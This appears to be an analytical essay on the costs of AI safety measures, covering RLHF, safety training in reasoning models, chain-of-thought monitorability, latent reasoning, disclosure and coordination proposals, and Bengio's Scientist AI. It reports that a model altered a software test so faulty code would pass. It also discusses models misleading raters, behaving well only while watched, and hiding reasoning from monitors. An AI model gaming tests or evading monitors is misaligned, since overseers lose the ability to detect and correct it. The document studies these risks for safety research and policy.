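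Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models did much worse on a wide range of tests after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on nearly all of them than the same models without it, an improvement the researchers call an "alignment bonus". The training also improved the programming of models already specialised in code, probably by making them better at following instructions. Much of the bonus may therefore come from making existing abilities easier to use, which still benefits buyers.

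### What safety training costs reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, reopened the question. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight reasoning model of early 2025, trained it to reason, then added a stage to make it more helpful and harmless. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) imitated this sequence on a smaller scale by training a finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests.

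Learning to reason raised the share of harmful questions to which the model gave harmful answers from 17% to 60%. Training it on short, direct refusals cut that share to under 1%, but its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it had scored before learning to reason. Training on refusals with long explanations lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions. Training another reasoning model on the same explained refusals lowered its score on a science test by eight points and made its answers no safer.

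A third model lost only one point on that test. The explained refusals had come from a closely related model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that examples do less damage when they resemble a model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a 7-billion-parameter model put the safety examples into its own words before training on them. With short refusals, the rewording recovered 30 of the 39 points that the model otherwise lost, and safety fell only slightly. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate the safety examples itself, and also reports a better balance between safety and reasoning.

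Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, nearly eliminated the loss in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They mixed safety problems with mathematics, coding and other tasks, and rewarded several aspects of a safe answer separately. At each training step there is one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. When the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. If g_s and g_r are the two changes, written as vectors, and their product g_s·g_r is negative, it replaces g_s with

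g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

For example, if the safety change is (1, −1) and the reasoning change is (0, 1), the method keeps (1, 0). The method fully protects reasoning only when the steps are very small. Leaving it out lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by only one to three points on the two capability tests reported, so it accounts for a small part of the result.

| Study | Parameters | Safety training | Capability before (%) | Capability after (%) |
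|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Explained refusals | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Mixed tasks, several rewards | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Mixed tasks, several rewards | 73.4 | 73.8 |

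The three studies used different tests and starting models, so only the change within each row is very informative. Even the size of that change depends on the set-up. Training on STAR-1, a collection of safety examples, lowered scores by 17 points in Xie's experiment and 4 in Sun's, on different models of the same size. The drop may be smaller for a frontier developer that trains for safety and reasoning together than for academics who add safety to somebody else's finished model.

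Even the best case has some drawbacks. When Sun and colleagues applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 22% of a set of harmless requests, up from 5%. Many of those requests were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but reasoning scores don't measure these refusals.

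Reviews of the evidence differ mainly in emphasis. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

### The case for a negative tax

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argues that alignment can have a negative tax, meaning that it improves a model's performance. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-4 was safer and far more useful than its base model, and competitors had to adopt the same kind of training whether or not they cared about safety. AE Studio wants researchers to look for more methods like this, ideally one that removes the risk of catastrophe and improves performance so much that nobody could compete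 without it.

The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it pursues neglected approaches to alignment and has asked government and industry to fund such work on a larger scale. It also presents alignment to American policymakers as a competitive advantage, which is easier to sell than a warning.

Some of AE Studio's evidence is weaker than it looks. AE Studio called OpenAI's reasoning model o1 the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documents don't reveal whether it trained o1 that way. Another commenter questioned the main example, training on human feedback, by arguing that a model would probably lose no ability, and might gain some, if developers told raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. On this view, the gain in ability comes from the helpfulness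 training, and training for harmlessness still reduces ability.

The most serious objection is that work on alignment may make today's systems more useful on average, while a safe AI powerful enough to transform society may still be harder to build than a dangerous one. As an invented example, suppose a method makes every model 10% more useful, but a safe transformative system would take ten more years of research and a dangerous one five. The method has a negative tax today, but even if every developer adopts it, the dangerous system still comes first.

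AE Studio accepted the distinction. It replied that it meant methods whose safety is inseparable from their usefulness, so that a developer who wants the most capable system has to take both. RLHF doesn't meet that standard, and AE Studio concedes that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't work for much more powerful systems. The company's own candidates, such as building concern for other agents into an AI's goals, are mostly still proposals.

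### Whether it sped up the race

Critics say that RLHF turned a research curiosity into a product. One of them, replying to Christiano in early 2023, called RLHF almost the only real difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The same critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano had just published an assessment of the research, and he thought it had sped up AI only slightly. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought training on good example conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have worked nearly as well. His wild guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

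Christiano and the critic disagreed less about investment than about timing. The critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so RLHF would account for at least four to eight weeks.

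Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards some users in February 2023. The critic took this as proof that RLHF had made chatbots fit to sell, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Bing without it. Others blamed poor training examples for the behaviour. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the case is weak evidence for either explanation.

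Christiano also argued that the research had made AI safer. More ambitious proposals, including debate, need the same components, and researchers can't easily study the failures of a basic method until someone has built it. Holding the method back would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made the change more sudden when they found out.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF by saying that others would have developed it soon anyway, but if so, its benefit was small as well as its harm. The critic recalled that people in the field had defended their work by saying that nobody else would do it. Christiano answered that doing it early, before it mattered commercially, let safety researchers start sooner on the next problem. That benefit is real but modest, and its size depends on how much they did with the extra time. He thought there was a stronger case against safety-minded researchers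 helping to train large language models such as GPT-3, where the purpose of the work was to increase capability.

### Whether to avoid useful safety work

Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts on how to choose research, advises safety researchers to avoid capability externalities, which are side effects that make models more capable in general. Image classifiers, for example, get better at noticing unfamiliar images as they become more accurate, so a researcher could report progress on safety just by building a more accurate classifier. The series recommends measuring both safety and general capability, and looking for methods that improve safety by more than general progress would have anyway. Defending models against deliberately misleading inputs meets this standard because it rarely raises ordinary accuracy.

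Training on human preferences often rewards general ability as well as safety, because people prefer smarter models. The series suggests teaching models about ethics instead, because concepts such as fairness and promise-keeping would help little with other tasks.

Christiano replied that avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for the sake of small delays. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one of capability than one unit of safety with none. He estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects on capabilities, they would speed up the field by less than 1%. He also doubted that the recommended topics are free of these side effects, since unreliable and untruthful answers keep companies from using AI, and fixing them makes AI more valuable.

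A defender of the advice answered that commercial value differs from general intelligence, and that only general intelligence should count. The defender agreed that the goal is a good ratio of safety to capability, but did not trust researchers under competitive pressure to judge that ratio in their own favourite projects. The defender therefore preferred a stricter rule, which would leave less room for self-deception.

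This is persuasive as a warning about motives, but it is too strict as a general rule. It would have ruled out RLHF, and it might rule out any safety method that customers want. Christiano accepted a narrower rule, that researchers shouldn't build larger models merely to study their dangers sooner. He also thought critics should object when a laboratory generates hype around a product, because hype speeds up the race more than the safety research behind the product does.

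### What competition selected

RLHF didn't need the years of catching up that the competitiveness trap involves, because developers added it to models already at the frontier. It became part of the prevailing paradigm without displacing anything. It also spread unevenly, starting with the parts that customers could notice.

InstructGPT was a commercial success and was good at following instructions, including harmful ones. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps the model's greatest limitation and left training it to refuse for later work. Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and found that the two often conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on judgements of one did worse than chance at judging the other. A reward model trained on both did well at each, but a developer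 can leave out the harmlessness judgements.

Most leading developers train on human feedback because a chatbot that helps with a crime or insults its users is bad for business. Refusing harmless requests also hurts business, so competition favours only enough refusal to prevent a scandal. Raters miss hidden faults just as customers do, so a system that behaves well only while people are checking earns the same score as one that is safe. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews some evidence that this kind of training can change a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning, although researchers have shown this only for particular models.

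Buyers would judge a new paradigm the same way. If its safety resulted in fewer errors or more obedient agents, they would adopt it for those reasons. In an open market, protection against a rare catastrophe would spread only if it was inseparable from something buyers wanted.

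## Readable reasoning when hidden reasoning may be cheaper

The leading AI systems of 2026 already do much of their reasoning in words that people can read, a feature many safety researchers would want in a safer paradigm. Because this design is already competitive, its advocates don't need to advance the frontier, but they do need to keep developers from abandoning it. A model can also reason in its internal numbers, which researchers call latent reasoning or neuralese, and this may turn out to be cheaper. If the saving exceeds the tolerated margin, the first two premises of the trap are enough to imply that developers will abandon readable reasoning.

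### Why models reason in words

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce one token at a time by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. During a pass, each layer's results feed only the layers above it, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in a row. To build on the top layer's result, the model has to write a token, which the next pass reads at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must go through the chain of thought.

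People can usually understand a model's written reasoning because the model first learned to use words by imitating human text. A model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, but on easier ones it may only tend to do so. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency a weaker basis for oversight because it can change.

A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the chain of thought and flag or block an action before it happens. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a model that wrote that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this kind of monitoring using 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions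 and answers. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor.

A chain of thought can omit considerations that influenced the model, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though an alarming one is good evidence that something is wrong.

Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models far better at mathematics and programming, not because it made them safer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) names it alongside training on human feedback as an alignment advance that depended on general progress in AI. The commercial reason for readable reasoning disappears if another method gives the same ability at lower cost.

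### How latent reasoning works

At the end of each pass a transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers. An ordinary model uses the vector to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one token and passes only that token on. A latent-reasoning model feeds the vector itself back in as the next input. After several such steps it returns to ordinary text and writes its answer. For a prompt x, each new state depends on the prompt and the earlier states,

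z_(k+1) = f(x, z_1, …, z_k),

and the answer depends on x and the whole series of states. None of the states is a word.

A vector can hold much more information than a token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. Each of its vectors has 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much. A model can't use all of this capacity, but a vector might let it represent several possible next steps at once, whereas writing a token commits it to one.

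A latent step takes about as much computation as writing a token, so latent reasoning saves computation only if it takes fewer steps. But it is harder to train, because the model has to compute latent states one after another, whereas with written reasoning the developer already has all the words and can process every position at once.

### What the experiments found

*Reflections on Neuralese* describes an early test in which GPT-2 small performed roughly as well with a third to a tenth as many reasoning steps. The original paper, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), reports more varied results. Accuracy fell from about 43% to 34% on school arithmetic problems but rose from about 78% to 97% on one set of logic puzzles.

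Even a tenfold cut in reasoning steps would reduce a system's total computation by less than tenfold, because reading the prompt and writing the answer also take computation. Suppose reasoning takes 80% of the computation for a job, a figure invented for illustration. Cutting the reasoning to a third would lower the total to 47%, so the version with readable reasoning would use about 2.1 times as much computation as the one with hidden reasoning. Cutting it to a tenth would lower the total to 28%, and the readable version would use about 3.6 times as much. The difference would be smaller for jobs with long prompts and little reasoning.

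*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written and latent reasoning in versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. One latent method, CODI, trains the model so that its internal state just before the answer matches the state it would have after written reasoning. The other, SIM-CoT, also trains a decoder to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent state.

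| Type of reasoning | Arithmetic problems correct (%) | Common-sense questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| Written | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Latent (CODI) | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 56.1 | 64.4 |

On arithmetic, latent reasoning gave more than four fifths of the improvement that written reasoning gave. The common-sense questions don't help much in choosing between the two, because the model did best on them with no reasoning at all. The written reasoning in the arithmetic test was unusually brief, with equations such as 3*400=1200 instead of the paragraphs that a commercial reasoning model produces, so replacing it with latent reasoning saved fewer words.

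These models are tiny by commercial standards. The results show that latent reasoning can work and shorten the process, but they don't show that it would beat written reasoning in frontier models.

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint. They gave each model the same problem with and without a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. If adding the sentence changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they counted the model as relying on the hint. The monitors saw only the version with the hint. Some read text, and others, called probes, read the numbers inside the model.

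A probe that read the model's internal numbers as it wrote its answer was the most consistent monitor, and it worked for both written and latent reasoning. On arithmetic, monitors that read the written reasoning could match the probe, because a model that followed the hint often wrote equations that didn't lead to its answer. A monitor trained on latent states translated back into words did about as well on arithmetic, but not on common-sense questions. Performance stayed steady on unfamiliar arithmetic problems but fell on unfamiliar common-sense questions.

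Latent reasoning can therefore sometimes be monitored. But the researchers had full access to the model and trained their probes on labelled examples of the one behaviour they were looking for. Someone who reads a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody anticipated, and the probes are a poor substitute for that.

### How much a model can do between words

An experiment can test a latent-reasoning model only after somebody has trained it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure that needs only the model's design. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable output and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count once. Multiplying four inputs by their weights therefore adds 1 to the depth, and summing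 the four products adds 2, because the computer can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. In general, summing n numbers adds log₂ n to the depth.

The strict definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated upper bounds. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, so a model 27 times larger has a bound only 2.6 times higher. Text length also has little effect. The larger model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the length adds 20 operations.

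By contrast, the architecture can change depth enormously. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of entries in each vector.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with K latent reasoning steps | K L (log T + log D) |
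| Model with unreadable memory that persists between tasks | No fixed limit |

Latent reasoning multiplies depth by the number of hidden steps. A thousand steps would raise the bound on depth for the largest Gemma 3 model from about 11,700 to nearly 12 million. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, used a similar measure and found no open-weight model with readable reasoning that exceeded 17,000.

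The results depend on which outputs count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. The model's depth bound is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model if people can understand what passes from one step to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't.

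In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count outputs as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat them as another type of data. This standard is deliberately lenient, since text still counts if later training has made it illegible in practice. Anyone who knows the design can therefore apply the measure before training starts, but it can't detect a gradual decline in the text's legibility.

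A design that saves computation can also have less depth, which favors readable reasoning. Many developers save computation with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Using the same automatic method for both, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time, and 11,268 for a conventional Gemma 3 model that uses about as many. They used a much shorter text for the first figure, but text length has only a small effect.

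### The monitorability tax

Keeping reasoning readable may require more than avoiding latent steps, because larger models can do more in each ordinary pass. In a 2025 study, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation spanned two orders of magnitude, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. It compared their monitorability at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computation per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation, or the small loss of capability that a developer might accept instead, a monitorability tax.

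Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, for a total of 16,000 units. The smaller model uses 60% more computation, so the tax is 60%. If it needed only 5,000 tokens, it would use the same 10,000 units as the large model and there would be no tax.

The user may also have to wait longer. Even if the small model writes three times as fast, its 8,000 tokens take about 2.7 times as long as the large model's 1,000. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison. A programmer working with an assistant would notice the delay, but a company that checks contracts overnight might not.

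The study has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results noticeably departed from the pattern of the others. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the exchange rate could be worse on unfamiliar work.

Developers already show some willingness to pay for monitoring. OpenAI runs misalignment monitors whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a significant compute cost. But a developer can reduce or drop a monitor at any time, while moving a product to a smaller model or giving up a more efficient architecture affects everything the product does.

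A developer might also restore readability with extra training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable. If this works at larger scale, the tax could be no more than one extra training stage. But the method rewards the reasoning text itself, which many researchers advise against because the text may then stop reflecting how the model reaches its answers. Bakker and Anwar try to reduce that danger by leaving any monitor out of the reward.

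### Readability declines at the frontier

Monitorability looked fairly secure at the end of 2025. OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to shape their reasoning text on purpose, which made that text more trustworthy.

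In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better able to control its chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed both changes and also judged Astra better aligned. It took the decline in monitorability seriously and said that preserving monitorability remained a core goal of its research.

Two days before the release, *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. A model built this way, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the design is commercially appealing because it lets a smaller, cheaper model do more. Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation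 was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and did not deny that Astra uses recurrence.

A factor of two is tiny next to the thousandfold increase from a long latent chain, so Astra probably still has to write down much of its reasoning. But Redwood Research estimates that doubling depth by looping would equal years of ordinary transformer scaling. Redwood says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause.

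Pachocki gives three other reasons why OpenAI is less able to rely on reading chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining has made them more capable when they write no reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the last of these. It found that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, could also do more without written reasoning. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, although it calls both of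 its measures imperfect proxies. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

This makes readability harder to preserve. Better text prediction is one of the main reasons developers train larger models. If better prediction also weakens monitoring, a developer that avoids every kind of latent reasoning will still lose some readability each year. To stop the decline, it would have to develop better monitoring or give up some progress.

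### The coordination problem

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a coordination problem. Developers might be better off if they all kept their models' reasoning readable, but each might switch to hidden reasoning for fear that the others will.

Suppose there are two developers, and switching to hidden reasoning saves a developer $1 billion a year. If only one switches, it also wins $2 billion of business from the other. Each switch raises the risk of a serious accident, which costs each developer an expected $1.5 billion. The table shows one developer's gain or loss in billions of dollars a year, and all the figures are invented.

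| | Rival stays readable | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Stay readable | 0 | −3.5 |
| Switch | +1.5 | −2 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $1.5 billion better off by switching. Both therefore switch and lose $2 billion each, although they would have lost nothing if neither had switched. Neither developer takes the harm to everyone else into account.

A penalty of more than $1.5 billion for switching would solve the problem. If hidden reasoning saved $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion. If it saved nothing and won no customers, neither developer would want to switch, so they would need no agreement. This is why Delaney and colleagues say the choice of policy depends on how large the monitorability tax is relative to the benefit to society. Voluntary agreements between companies may be enough if the tax is small, but a large tax may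 call for domestic law or an international agreement.

Each of these requires a way to check compliance, and the paper sketches some. It also recommends steps that make sense whatever the tax turns out to be: developers should publish monitorability evaluations, governments should prepare the means of verification, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case efforts to keep the present ones fail.

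An agreement could also backfire. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of direct training on a model's reasoning could make the model much better aligned. A firm promise to protect the chain of thought in its present form might rule out such methods. An agreement that covers only some developers would also give the rest a cost advantage, which might shift customers towards the less readable systems.

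### A limit on architecture or on results

Developers could agree not to build latent-reasoning models, or they could agree to keep their models monitorable by any method. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* opens with a proposal of the second kind. Under it, a laboratory would use a model internally only if the model failed to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers did their best to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any interpretability methods the laboratory uses in practice.

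The proposal suits people who disagree about latent reasoning. Someone who thinks interpretability tools will make hidden reasoning safe can use those tools to try to pass the test. A laboratory that fails can improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. The test also covers every cause of lower monitorability, including causes such as better pretraining that a ban on certain architectures would miss.

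Someone replying in the same discussion argues that the test comes too late. By the time a laboratory can run it, many people have spent months on the model and the company wants to release it. They will dispute how hard the testers should have tried and whether a partial repair is good enough, and the pressure will always favour release. Retraining with another architecture would be extremely expensive. Such tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour their designers thought to include.

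The harm may be hard to see at first, too. The first model built on a new architecture might be about as monitorable as its predecessor, but unwritten reasoning might then improve faster with each generation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longest task a model can do without written reasoning doubles with each generation under the old design and triples under the new. After one generation, the new design is ahead by a factor of 1.5, which testers could easily attribute to other causes. After four, it is ahead by a factor of about five, and the laboratory has already built its research programme around the new design.

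The first author answered that a feature is easier to remove from the next model when there is clear evidence that it does harm. That is true if the evidence arrives in time. The reply proposed making both commitments, or having laboratories publish their monitorability results without requiring a set score, which would give them less reason to manipulate the tests.

A limit on opaque serial depth would work better than a ban on named architectures. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, so a ban on loops would forbid a harmless design. A depth limit would treat the two alike and still exclude long latent chains, and a laboratory could check compliance before training. It would not stop the slower decline in readable reasoning that comes with better pretraining, so developers would still need to test results to detect that decline.

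### What developers disclose and promise

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, recommended norms in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief says that, "all else equal", developers should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. They should also prefer not to train the chain of thought to look nice. The "all else equal" condition leaves open what developers should do when hidden reasoning is cheaper. The brief does suggest that a developer might turn down a slight gain in capability that would make reasoning much less legible, but it doesn't settle whether to give up larger gains.

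OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning process since its first reasoning model, and Pachocki says it hid chains of thought from users mainly to protect the reasoning from that pressure. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets from OpenAI's evaluation suite (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), which lets other developers run the same tests. Pachocki's statement about depth was much less informative. He gave no exact figure, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the statement.

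*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and report four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the chain of thought helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reports all four, but each indicator is reported by at least one developer. Full disclosure therefore looks feasible, and a company that omits an indicator could not claim that no rival has reported it.

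Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further by asking companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include research prototypes, because it is easier for a company to abandon a design before building products on it. Outsiders would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. About every six months, independent experts would also review each company's evidence on monitorability and run their own experiments.

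Redwood also wants each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, and to reveal roughly how much of its research goes into architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. These disclosures would ease the fear that drives the coordination problem, because a developer that can see its rivals have not switched to such architectures has less reason to switch first. They would not reduce the performance lost by keeping reasoning readable, and they could increase the fear if they revealed that a rival had already switched and gained from it.

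### Readable circuits at a far higher price

Some researchers want to make the model's internal computation readable as well. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others, which makes it very hard to trace how the model reaches a result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with most of the connections set to zero. They could then isolate the few parts that carry out a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

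These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If costs fell as fast as they did for GPT-4-level capability, a model with a thousandfold penalty would take about two years to become as cheap as an ordinary model is today. Few buyers would wait that long, and nobody has shown that the method works at commercial scale. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections.

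They suggested building a series of readable models, up to about GPT-3's ability, for researchers to study, and using sparse models to help explain ordinary ones. They did not propose to replace frontier models with this design. Models built for study don't have to compete for customers, so they can be useful even with the kind of very large tax that Leike accepted for in-house research.

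## Scientist AI, a non-agentic alternative funded by governments

Researchers who defend readable reasoning want to keep a feature of current frontier models, while Yoshua Bengio wants to change the design itself. Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025. It aims to build Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares this system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

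His team thinks that current training methods give AI systems goals nobody chose. A model that imitates human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Training on human feedback then rewards the model for its effect on the people who rate it, which can teach it to flatter or mislead them.

### How the design works

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts with the training data, which software sorts into two kinds of record before training. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and the date. If a company says its product is safe, the record is evidence only that the company said so (Lu and Bengio, 2026, *AI Safety*). The system has to estimate whether the product is actually safe.

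Suppose that the product is as likely to be safe as not, and that the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't. The company's statement then raises the probability of safety only from 50% to 54%. The same statement from a laboratory that would make it 90% of the time about a safe product and 10% of the time about an unsafe one would raise it from 50% to 90%. (These figures are invented.)

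A neural network called the predictor learns to estimate such probabilities for any statement y in any context x. Its target is

P(y | x, D),

the probability that Bayes' rule gives after taking account of the whole dataset D, starting from assumptions that favour simpler theories of the world. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the network approximates it. A companion model, the Explainer, suggests facts that might account for what people said, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. People can read these explanations, much as they can read a chain of thought.

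Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The dataset stays fixed during training, and developers may not choose between versions of the predictor based on their effects in use. Later events can enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary records. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. Roughly, it means that swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand makes no difference to the training.

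The predictor only answers questions. Separate code, called the scaffold, acts on the answers and uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer or letting an agent act, the scaffold gets the predictor's estimates of the probability of a specified harm with and without that action. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would block an action that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, a log-odds increase of 1.1, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.4. Designers therefore need a lower threshold for harms that are already likely.

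Publishing a forecast can make it come true. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, while a reassuring forecast can prevent one. Either would then be accurate, so honesty alone doesn't determine which to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, which must follow written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm.

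### What the formal argument proves

Bengio and colleagues set out to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They group all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures distance from the Bayesian target. Their theorem is

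P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

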